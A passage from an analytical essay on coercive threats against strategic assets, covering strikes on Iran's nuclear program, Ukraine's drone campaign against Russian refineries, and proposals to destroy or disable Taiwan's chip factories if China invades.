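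Stuxnet had no value as a threat while it was working, because the attackers needed the Iranians to mistake sabotage for faulty equipment. After its discovery, Iran could clean its computers and take precautions. Later sabotage may have backfired. Within days of an explosion that cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

### The ultimatum of 2025

In 2015 Iran agreed with the major powers to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and accept extra inspections. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In April 2025 he threatened to strike Iran's nuclear facilities unless it made a new deal, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump envoy says Iran must ‘eliminate’ uranium enrichment programme*. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested in an interview that Iran could keep enriching to 3.67 percent.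 A day later he said Iran had to eliminate enrichment altogether.

A rival facing demands like these cannot tell what would satisfy the threatener. When the threats were made, the latest IAEA estimate was that Iran had 274.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By 13 June it had 440.9 kilograms, an increase of about three fifths. Some of the increase may predate the threats, but they did not stop the stock from growing.

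Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were to meet again. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the United States and Iran were negotiating again, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, attended talks in Geneva on the 17th and 26th. The United States and Israel attacked on the 28th. Being attacked twice during negotiations must have lowered the value Iran placed on complying (A in the strike arithmetic).

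### What the strikes destroyed

Trump declared that the June 2025 raids had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's program. But NZ Herald's *After the US bombing, there's still doubt about the results* reported that the Israeli military initially thought a dozen American bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each had seriously damaged Fordow without destroying it. More than a year later, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, reported that the one above-ground enrichment plant had been destroyed and the two underground plants had been at least badly damaged. Most observers believed that the underground plants no longer worked. As of October 2026, not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching uranium.

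Estimates of the delay varied widely. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a few months and leaked within days. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon estimated one to two years. India TV's *Iran now incapable of building nuclear weapons* reported Vice President JD Vance's claim that the attack had set Iran back "by years".

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rebuilding three enrichment plants could take years, but enriching an existing stock from 60 to 90 percent for one bomb needs relatively few centrifuges. In *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, people familiar with American intelligence said that before June 2025 analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in about nine months to a year. By these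 estimates, the raids added three to nine months.

That estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war that Trump had started partly to stop an Iranian bomb. American aircraft had concentrated on conventional military targets, and few nuclear targets remained that they could destroy easily and safely. But the estimate is of how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and that time should have shortened if Iran had restored its plants during those eleven months. The unchanged estimate therefore also suggests that Iran had recovered little of what it lost.

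### The uranium that inspectors cannot find

The strikes mostly destroyed what the Iranians could not move. They had piped the centrifuges together and bolted them to concrete floors, but the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in casks that would fit in the boots of about ten cars. The NZ Herald reported growing evidence that Iran had moved this uranium before the American raid because Iran took Trump's threats seriously. If so, making the threats believable reduced what the strikes could achieve.

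Until the bombing began, inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from early June, lists seven facilities that held nuclear material and were affected by the 2025 attacks. Iran had not told inspectors what condition any of them was in. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only one of the country's declared facilities, the Bushehr power plant. They could not verify the size or location of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges, or whether enrichment had stopped. They relied on commercial satellite images to assess most damage from the 2026 war, such as the wrecked entrance buildings at Natanz.

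Some of these gaps in inspectors' knowledge predate the bombing. Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and IAEA (2025) concluded that inspectors could not restore their record of centrifuge production. Because of the war, they also lost their record of the uranium.

The agency thinks 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In March 2026 Grossi said that a little over 200 kilograms was probably still in tunnels at Isfahan, which would be enough for four or five weapons by the same measure. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance.

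A fourth enrichment plant is also unaccounted for. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, the day Israel attacked. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained uranium.

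### The position in late 2026

Trump has continued to threaten nuclear sites since the 2026 war began. He has also threatened power plants, and Iran responded by threatening American data centers in the Gulf. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported in September that he had repeatedly threatened Pickaxe Mountain, a buried site near Natanz. The IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

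Neither measure had secured the uranium by the beginning of December. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, from November, reports that the secretary of Iran's security council ruled out sending it abroad under any deal with the United States. Ten days later, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called giving it up a "red line". Trump said on 12 November that he did not need an agreement to end the war.

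Iran's objections to inspection are partly about assurance. With Russia and China, it demanded a complete end to hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks before verification could resume, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. Iran's mission in Vienna also claimed that attackers could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, calls such claims pretexts and argues that openness is the surest protection against attack. Iran was under inspection when Israel bombed it in 2025, so its officials have some reason to doubt that openness would protect it, though their claims may well be pretexts.

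### Knowledge, dispersal and burial

The damage from a strike lasts longest when the rival cannot rebuild alone. Syria apparently depended on North Korea for its reactor, and never replaced it. Iraq could not replace its French reactor either, but it had scientists who could attempt another route to a bomb. Iran makes its own centrifuges, and Israel has killed many of its scientists to weaken its ability to rebuild. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended, an effect not included in estimates of enrichment time.

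Knowledge also weakens threats, because, as with refineries, a rival that expects to rebuild has less to fear.

Dispersal has an especially large effect when any one surviving store is enough. Suppose the attacker has a 0.8 chance of finding and destroying each store, and that the chances are independent. With n stores, the chance of destroying them all is

q = 0.8ⁿ

Two stores lower q to 0.64, three to about 0.51 and four to 0.41. In the earlier strike example, the rival gives up only if pq reaches 0.5. With three stores, it would have to be about 98 percent sure of an attack to give up, and with four it would not give up even if it were certain of one. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent could be split among ten stores, each holding enough for a weapon. In practice the chances for each store are not independent, since one informer might reveal every location, and moving the casks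 exposes them to surveillance. The uranium would also need further enrichment, so an attacker could look for the centrifuges instead.

Burial reduces q even when the site's location is known. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's program, told Reuters that the uranium was probably deep underground where American weapons could not reach it. By the spring of 2026, American officials were considering ground raids to retrieve it from Isfahan, which would be much more dangerous than bombing. But tunneling takes time and money, so a threat that drives a program underground may slow it while making it harder to destroy.

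Iran began building another underground complex in December 2025, six months after the first American strikes. *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026) relays satellite analysis by Albright's institute, which places the site midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain and calls the pace of construction unusually fast. The institute does not know what the site is for. It may have a military purpose, such as missiles, but the analysts could not rule out a nuclear one.

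## Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and since the spring of 2024 Ukraine has been attacking Russian oil refineries, mostly with long-range drones. Russia cannot move these plants, whereas Iran probably moved much of its enriched uranium before American bombers arrived in June 2025. One of the largest refineries, at Kirishi, is about 800 kilometers from the border, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine hits major Russian refinery as Moscow strikes power grid* (2026), and Ukraine's army has no prospect of capturing it.

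Ukrainian officials say the campaign is meant to disrupt fuel supplies to Russian troops and cut the revenue that pays for the invasion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strikes key oil refinery in southern Russia, hitting 3 processing units* (2026). After strikes on two refineries in August 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that "Russia must choose peace", The Irish Times' *Ukraine strikes Russian oil refineries in ‘long range’ attacks* (2026) reports. Defence24's *Ukraine has hit Russian refineries and an airport. More successful deep-strike attacks* (2026) reproduces a November statement in which the General Staff went further and spoke of compelling Russia to end its aggression.

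The first of these aims is resource denial, and the last is compellence on a very large scale, since Russia would have to give up a war. A smaller demand is that Russia stop attacking the Ukrainian power grid. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war is more attacks* (2025) argued that hitting refineries was the best way to counter those attacks. Zelensky later offered to stop the strikes if Russia left the grid alone.

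### From the border regions to Siberia

In 2024 Ukraine could regularly strike only refineries near the border, around Krasnodar and Rostov. *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?* (Vakulenko, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, reports that most of the refineries attacked that year kept running at least in part and were back at full output within weeks. By the late summer of 2025 the drones flew farther and carried more explosive. OSW, a research center in Warsaw, counted more than 30 strikes on at least 16 refineries in three months (OSW, 2025).

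After a break in January 2026, Ukraine resumed its strikes in mid-March by attacking oil export terminals, which were poor targets. Vakulenko (2026) reports in *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* that two weeks of strikes on the Baltic port of Ust-Luga hit sixteen of its fifty-four storage tanks and badly damaged five. Shipments stopped temporarily, but in the second half of April Russia's seaborne oil exports were above their average for the previous three years.

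Ukraine then resumed its strikes on refineries, carrying out 26 in April and May. In June, drones got through Moscow's heavy air defenses and hit both refining units at the city's refinery. The plant had replaced several older units in 2020 with two large ones close together, which was efficient in peacetime but made the refinery easier to shut down.

In July, Ukrainian drones reached Omsk, the Siberian city with Russia's largest refinery. Rigzone's *Russian Refinery Runs Plunge to Lowest in More Than 2 Decades* put their range at over 1,500 miles. By early December, only three refineries, all in Siberia or the Far East, were still out of reach, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported a strike on the Taneco refinery in Nizhnekamsk, Tatarstan, on the night of 3 December.

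Sustaining the strikes takes a lot of drones. Vakulenko wrote in June that the manufacturer of the model that hit Moscow was making about 100 a day, and that about a tenth of them reached their targets.

### Capacity hit and output lost

Russia has classified almost all its oil statistics, so outsiders estimate refinery throughput from tanker movements, satellite images and industry contacts. Headlines often instead give the total capacity of the refineries that drones have hit, which is a more alarming number. In the autumn of 2025, some news outlets claimed that Russia had lost 38 percent of its refining capacity. Vakulenko pointed out that this was the combined capacity of every refinery attacked in August and September, and so an upper limit on the loss. A 38 percent loss would have left throughput at 4 million barrels a day, but analysts estimated just under 5 million.

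Some of the figures below come from Reuters' industry sources, as relayed by Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline* and MarineLink's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November*. The rest come from the data firm Kpler, as reported in Arab News' *Russian oil refinery runs at 21-year lows after drone attacks, Kpler says*.

| Period | Capacity hit or out of use | Throughput, barrels a day | Source |
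|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 20 percent offline | About 5.1 million, a fall of 3 to 6 percent | Kyiv Post |
| Mid-July 2026 | 58 percent attacked or down | 3.8 million | Arab News |
| November 2026 | 54 percent, at refineries hit since late October | About 3 million, 45 percent below late October | MarineLink |

Idle equipment explains much of the gap. Let x be the share of capacity that the strikes knock out, and y the share that was idle beforehand. If refiners can start up all the idle units, throughput falls by

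(x − y)/(1 − y)

Vakulenko puts Russia's refining capacity at 327 million tons a year and actual refining at up to 270 million, which leaves about 17 percent idle. He writes 22 percent, but that does not match his own totals. If strikes disable 20 percent of capacity, the formula gives a fall in refining of just under 4 percent, within the range that Reuters' sources reported for 2025. Spare capacity at Ploiești also reduced the effect of the American raid in 1943.

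Partial damage and quick repair explain more of the gap. Drones hit the Volgograd refinery on 13 and 14 August 2025, and it was running fully again by the 25th. Russian refineries also tend to have more capacity for distillation, the first separation of crude, than their later stages can handle. Losing one of two identical distillation columns is therefore likely to cut a refinery's gasoline output by about 30 percent rather than half.

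By November 2026 much of this spare capacity was gone. Refineries were using about three quarters of their nominal capacity in late October. With a quarter idle and 54 percent knocked out, the formula predicts a fall of 39 percent, while the reported fall was 45 percent. Earlier strikes had presumably wrecked some of the idle units, so those units could not replace the lost capacity.

But late October was a high starting point, because Ukraine had eased its strikes for about two weeks. When Reuters' sources made their estimate, average throughput for November was only 5 to 10 percent below September and October. The full-month average was probably lower. Hindustan Times' *Russia's oil refinery runs plunge to lowest in over two decades* cites the research firm Rystad Energy as putting throughput at 2.6 to 2.7 million barrels a day late in the month. Zelensky's claim in mid-November that Ukraine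 had "neutralized" more than 55 percent of capacity is close to Reuters' count of capacity at affected refineries, which is not the same as lost output.

### Repairs under sanctions

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing governments, underestimated the damage. In the autumn of 2025 it forecast that Russian refining would not exceed 5 million barrels a day by June 2026, according to oEnergetice.cz's *IEA: Russia's revenue from oil product exports fell again in September*. It estimated that Russia actually refined 3.8 million barrels a day that June, 1.6 million fewer than a year earlier. In September 2026 it cut its forecast for the next 18 months to 4 million barrels a day, 30 percent below the pre-invasion level.

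Part of the reason is that the drones increasingly hit secondary units, which turn distilled oil into saleable fuel. Distillation units are fairly easy to repair, but secondary units need imported parts. РБК-Украина's *Минус 30% от довоенного уровня*, a Ukrainian report on the IEA's September outlook, says that replacing a secondary unit or restarting it can take six to eight months, and that sanctions restrict access to spare equipment. Refineries keep reopening after repairs despite the sanctions, and no published figure separates the delay caused by sanctions from the delay caused by heavier damage.

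Slower repairs let Ukraine attack each plant less often. Repairs at Volgograd took only eleven days in 2025, but the Ukrainian defense ministry says that Russia spent two months repairing the Syzran and Kuibyshev refineries after attacks in September 2026, and that drones set both on fire again on 25 November. The ministry is not a neutral source, but the owner of the Slavyansk-on-Kuban refinery gave reporters a similar account. The Straits Times' *Ukraine claims strike that damaged Russian oil refinery* reports that, according to the owner, a September attack stopped production there and a second attack, on 26 November, hit during repairs.

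Repeated repairs may also weaken the plants, as they seem to have done at Leuna in 1944. Vakulenko notes that emergency repairs and repeated heating and cooling greatly stress damaged units, and that outsiders don't know how close some refineries are to breaking point. The Daily Beast's *Humiliated Putin’s Nightmare Deepens After ‘Overwhelming’ Attacks* quotes the IEA's view that "the patchwork nature of repairs" was likely having a cumulative effect.

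### Shortages, prices and exports

According to Reuters' sources in Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drone attacks slash Russian petrol production by 24%* (2026), Russia produced 2.5 million tons of gasoline in November 2026, 24 percent less per day than in October, while demand was up to 3.1 million tons. Russia imported 370,000 tons of motor fuel by sea, mostly gasoline, and perhaps 130,000 tons of gasoline from Belarus, which together would cover most of the gap. This helps explain why Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak could admit to a shortage but say that consumers had not yet felt it. However, one large company was limiting drivers to 60 liters.

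Other estimates of the gasoline shortfall differ widely. Ukrainian military intelligence puts it at a little over 11 percent, according to UNN's *They don’t pour it into a canister* (2026). UA.News' *W Rosji po atakach na rafinerie pojawił się rekordowy niedobór benzyny* reports an estimate of 43 percent from an analyst at RAND, an American research organization. His figure for demand is close to Reuters', so the difference is in output, and he may be describing the worst days of the month.

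Pump prices are a poor measure of the shortage because the government pays refiners to sell gasoline at home for as much as 30 rubles a liter below its market value. Prices rose by only 0.5 percent in the week to 23 November, the largest weekly increase since early September. Scarcity appears mainly as queues and purchase limits. In July, drivers in several regions waited for hours.

The Russian government has also restricted fuel exports to protect domestic supply. It limited them in the autumn of 2025, banned most diesel exports in July 2026, and by December had banned gasoline exports until the end of January 2027 and jet fuel exports until the end of March. Russia had been the world's largest seaborne exporter of diesel.

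The loss of revenue is harder to establish, because Russia can export the crude it doesn't refine. The Greek news site Newsit reported in September that exports of oil products had almost stopped, but crude exports in July and August were about 23 percent higher than in February, according to Kpler. Crude earns less than fuel, but the war with Iran had pushed the oil price above $100 a barrel. Ukraine says the strikes have cost Russia tens of billions of dollars this year. This is possible, but no independent figure confirms it.

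### The moratorium of March 2025

Each country could damage energy sites that the other wanted to protect, which gave them something to trade. On 18 March 2025, President Trump and President Putin agreed by telephone on a 30-day halt to strikes on energy infrastructure, and Zelensky accepted the idea soon afterwards. A week later, after talks in Saudi Arabia, the Kremlin published a list of protected sites that included refineries, oil depots, pipelines, power plants and dams. The Kremlin counted the 30 days from the call and said that either side could withdraw if the other broke the terms. Russia and Ukraine signed no joint text, and no outside body monitored compliance.

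Russia and Ukraine accused each other of breaches almost immediately. Russia complained of a drone attack on an oil depot in the Krasnodar region, and Ukraine complained of strikes on its power network. Each blamed the other for a fire at a gas metering station near Sudzha. In mid-April the Kremlin said that the month was over and that Putin had given no new instructions.

The moratorium may still have had some effect. Refinery strikes seem to have become less frequent that spring, and OSW dates the next wave to July. But both governments were also trying to look cooperative to Trump, who was pressing for a wider ceasefire, so fear of each other's strikes is only one possible reason for the decrease.

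### The truce of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, Trump announced on social media that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an energy ceasefire. He was concerned about American prices. Two days earlier he had announced a deal to let Russia sell diesel to the United States, and he had repeatedly blamed Ukraine's strikes for the price of diesel ahead of the midterm elections. Daily Sabah's *Moscow, Kyiv hold fire as Trump's energy cease-fire finally unfolds* reports that most analysts thought his war with Iran had affected the price far more. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, rejected the ceasefire idea on 12 October, according to KJZZ's *Russia hits Ukraine gas facilities after Trump claims 'energy ceasefire'* (2026).

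There was again no public text and no monitoring. Centrum.cz's *Trumpovo energetické příměří neplatilo ani den* (2026), a Czech account that draws on American reporting, describes a possible framework in which both sides would stop striking refineries first and perhaps power plants later. Ukraine has essentially one refinery, already badly damaged, while Russia has dozens. The first stage would therefore have protected Russia while requiring it to give up almost nothing, and Ukraine wanted the grid covered instead.

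Ukraine paused the strikes anyway for two or three days, after American officials reportedly threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons sales unless it did. Russia hit six Ukrainian energy sites on 12 October, appeared to hold back for one night, and then launched a large missile and drone attack on the night of 14 October. According to the Indian news outlet Aaj Tak, Zelensky told the Financial Times that the pause was over and repeated that Ukraine would spare the refineries if Russia spared its energy system. On 16 October, Putin ordered his forces to continue their air campaign.

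The little restraint there was came almost entirely from Ukraine, and American pressure explains it better than fear of Russian retaliation. That restraint may even have outlasted Zelensky's announcement, since Reuters found that Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks. A state that depends on an ally for weapons has to include the ally's displeasure in K, the cost of striking. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, took the American request as a compliment. Trump had once told Zelensky that he had no cards, and Sybiha said Ukraine had gone from "having no cards" to "not playing your cards."

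Russia had good reasons to want its refineries spared, including its recent promise to supply diesel to the United States. Ukraine had made a clear offer and shown that it could keep it, but Russia kept attacking the grid. Russia may have valued those attacks more than the refineries, or hoped that Washington would restrain Ukraine without Moscow having to concede anything. By 9 November, Kirishi was on fire and Russian strikes had left consumers without power in 12 Ukrainian regions.

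### Russian decisions

There is no public evidence that the strikes have changed Russia's war aims. In late November Putin vowed to respond to them. He has also called for new refineries in Siberia and the Far East, which would take years to build, so he is planning for a long conflict or at least wants to appear to be.

It is also unclear whether Russian troops have run short of fuel. Their vehicles depend heavily on diesel, and the RAND analyst estimated that even in late 2026 Russia was producing about 11 percent more diesel than it used. Ukrainian intelligence claims a diesel shortage of over 18 percent, but even if that is right, the government can cut civilian supplies before military ones. On Pape's account of coercion, this is a serious weakness of the strikes, because they punish Russian drivers with queues at filling stations but don't make the military plan fail.

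The pressure has grown considerably since 2025, however, and the Kremlin would be unlikely to admit that it was working. If Russia did make concessions, outsiders would still have to separate the effect of the strikes from those of sanctions, battlefield losses and American diplomacy.

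## Taiwan's chip factories

Russia has repaired many of its refineries with its own crews, though sanctions make some foreign parts hard to get. But a factory that makes advanced computer chips needs foreign parts and engineers even in normal operation. Most of the world's best chips come from Taiwan, an island of 23 million people about 160 kilometers from China. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Since 2021, American strategists have argued over whether someone should threaten to destroy Taiwan's chip factories, or fabs, if China invades. More recently, a few analysts have raised the opposite danger, that China might attack or blockade the fabs to hold back American AI.

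### What the world buys from Taiwan

AI companies train and run their systems mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs). American firms such as Nvidia design nearly all of the most powerful GPUs, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explain in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025).

*How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90 percent. Other figures are lower because they measure broader categories. In 2025, TSMC took 69.9 percent of all sales by foundries, the companies that make chips to order, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites an older estimate that Taiwan had 68 percent of the world's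 capacity for advanced chips, broadly defined, and a forecast that this share would fall to 60 percent in 2027.

TSMC's lead in the newest generation is less secure. Intel and Samsung both brought out devices with 2-nanometer chips in early 2026, months before the first device with TSMC's was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*. But Apple, Nvidia and other large buyers still had no other manufacturer that could supply enough advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* reported in April.

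A confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent. Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026) gives these figures, which come from The New York Times.

### Why a captured fab might not run

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that an invader who conquers an oil field gets the oil, as Japan did in the Dutch East Indies, but that captured chip factories would still depend on suppliers elsewhere. The factories need design software from the United States, South Korea and Europe, and specialty chemicals from Japan. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, China would have a stronger reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and reach the technological frontier at once.

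The hardest equipment to replace is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. Each machine is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million. Tin from the light source contaminates a mirror inside, which needs replacing about once a year. Silicon Canals reports that ASML's engineers must be on site for this kind of work. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post, says that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

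In October 2022, Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that China might get hold of the "golden hen" but would get no golden eggs from it, according to Gizmodo. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a smaller American military role abroad, also concludes that China could not resume chip production after an invasion.

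It is less clear how long China would remain unable to run captured fabs. Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, expects Chinese engineers would eventually find solutions that work well enough (McKinney, *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, 2024). They have already done more with older lithography machines than many observers expected, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with chips made on them. In June 2026, American officials suspected that EUV technology had leaked to China. ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine or its specialized parts there, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. A captured fab would probably stop fairly soon, but China might restore some production after several years, especially of older chips.

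### The "Broken Nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chip factories if China invaded. They took the title from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

They assumed that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. If Taiwan's friends could no longer make conquest look impossible, they would have to ensure that it would do China more harm than good.

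Taiwan would first buy weapons suited to fighting off a landing and prepare its people for a long resistance. It would then plan with Washington to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected the loss to paralyze its high-tech industries during the war and hurt its economy for years afterwards. They called this deterrence by punishment. China would lose chips it was already buying as well as the fabs it hoped to capture. The demolition inequality counts only the loss of the fabs, so the threat might deter China even where the inequality predicts an invasion.

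McKinney and Harris saw that Beijing might not believe Taiwan would wreck its most valuable industry. They suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once Taiwan had confirmed an invasion. Taiwan's leaders would also announce in advance that they would never let an enemy have the industry, which would make it harder to back down. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate the engineers and offer them refuge. In an interview about their article, McKinney said that a country can rebuild physical equipment but needs skilled people to do it.

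The plan also included threats unrelated to TSMC's buildings. Taiwan would publicly prepare missile strikes on chip plants in mainland China, and the United States would prepare to block chip exports to China. Washington might also signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. Washington would restate that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, to make restraint easier for Beijing. McKinney and Harris accepted that none of the punishments would be enough alone. They wanted to make Taiwan "unwantable", echoing Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want the island back yet because it was "not wantable".

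An automatic mechanism would not depend on a reluctant commander like the one at Palembang, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an invasion. If a blockade or bombardment could trigger the mechanism, Taiwan might lose its main industry in a crisis that could have ended in talks. If it went off only after troops landed, a 14-hour invasion would leave little time to fix anything that went wrong.

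### How much the fabs matter to Beijing

One objection from David Sacks (the analyst, not the Trump adviser), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, is that China wanted Taiwan before anyone made chips there, and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that China used force in the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, when the island had no chip industry. It also questions a precedent that McKinney and Harris cite, Sweden's threat to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded in the Second World War. Germany needed the ore for its war effort, while China's claim to Taiwan is also historical and ideological.

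McKinney replies that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded, because the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. The fabs now affect both the drawbacks and the benefits. He cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist and former government research official, who in June 2022 called for China to seize TSMC.

His reply is sound, but a change in expected losses or gains affects the decision only if the two are already close. Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued that losing the chip industry would be a minor loss to China compared with the war itself. Cliff (2022), in a podcast also titled *Broken Nest*, largely agrees. China's exports to the United States and Japan were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and would probably stop in a war over Taiwan. Cliff also thinks unification's value to Beijing is almost entirely symbolic, so outsiders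 cannot calculate how much it would sacrifice to achieve it.

The 16 percent loss in the 2022 study suggests that chips matter more than Cliff thinks. But China would probably suffer much of that loss in any invasion, because the factories would lose their suppliers even if Taiwan left them intact.

### The cost to Taiwan and everyone else

Chips make up about a fifth of Taiwan's economy, according to DW, and Taiwan's missiles also need them. At a conference in May 2023, Michèle Flournoy, a former American under secretary of defense, said destroying TSMC would cost the global economy two trillion dollars within the first year.

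McKinney finds this argument strange because an invasion would already have done enormous economic damage. He also asks whether the United States would want to keep buying advanced chips from occupied Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a conflict over Taiwan would cost more than $10 trillion, which supports his point about the scale of the damage, though the two estimates may not be comparable.

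Sacks considers demolition unnecessary because the United States could stop production at the captured fabs by barring its companies from servicing them. Those companies include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose equipment has no substitute. If he is right, demolition would also do less additional harm than Flournoy's figure suggests, at least at first.

But demolition would make the loss last longer. If Taiwan survived the war, its intact fabs could reopen when supplies returned, while wrecked ones would take years to rebuild. McKinney wants the loss to be permanent, because Beijing could otherwise hope to outlast or evade an embargo. He describes assurances that captured fabs would not work as almost an invitation to take them. That seems exaggerated, since fabs that don't work would give China little reason to start a war. He is more convincing when he argues that China might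 accept several years without production if it expected to master the technology eventually.

### Beijing's campaign and Taiwan's refusal

China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal of the "Broken Nest" article in December 2021. In October 2022, Bloomberg quoted an unnamed American official who described a White House contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its facilities in the worst case. Chen denied that anyone was planning this, and Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said that the military's war games had not included such an evacuation, according to Taiwan News.

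In February 2023, Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and Foreign Minister Qin Gang repeated the phrase in March. Then Congressman Seth Moulton, speaking at the same conference as Flournoy, mentioned the idea of telling China that "we're gonna blow up TSMC" if it invaded. He added that this was not necessarily the best strategy, according to Liberty Times. A clip without the qualification spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and FTV News (2023) reports that Taiwan's premier said the clip took Moulton's words out of context. Chiu responded that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, according to Taiwan News.

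Hioe (2023) points out that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war that Taiwan would resist, and that ideas like Moulton's fail to consider the Taiwanese. Sacks fears that such talk could weaken their will to fight by suggesting that Washington sees them as pawns. McKinney blames Chinese disinformation for much of the uproar, and says he and Harris never proposed that the United States act alone.

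Chinese officials may have campaigned against the threat because they took it seriously. But they had reason to publicize it even if they thought it was a bluff, because it turned Taiwanese opinion against the Americans.

Elbridge Colby, whom Trump nominated in December 2024 as under secretary of defense for policy, has gone further than McKinney and Harris. In February 2024 he wrote that "Disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan". Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors 'destroying TSMC' fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that he does not think destroying the factories should be left to Taiwan. The Trump administration does not appear to have adopted his position as policy.

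Beijing might find an American threat to destroy the factories easier to believe than a Taiwanese one, because the United States would lose less. In 1916, the British were similarly more willing than the Romanians to burn Romania's oil. But McKinney and Harris designed their proposal to avoid any American action that China would treat as an act of war, and an American bombing of Taiwan would defeat that purpose. The United States would also need Taiwan's consent or have to fight its armed forces.

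### Turning off the machines from a distance

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded. The South China Morning Post also carried the story, as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. It relied on anonymous sources, and both companies declined to comment. The sources said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable".

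McKinney welcomed the report as a modified version of his own idea. The threat is easier to believe because ASML and the Dutch government would lose much less than Taiwan by carrying it out. Chinese troops also could not threaten ASML's staff in the Netherlands as the Japanese threatened the demolition crews at Balikpapan. A remote command could stop many machines almost at once, and an accident would be less dangerous than one involving explosives.

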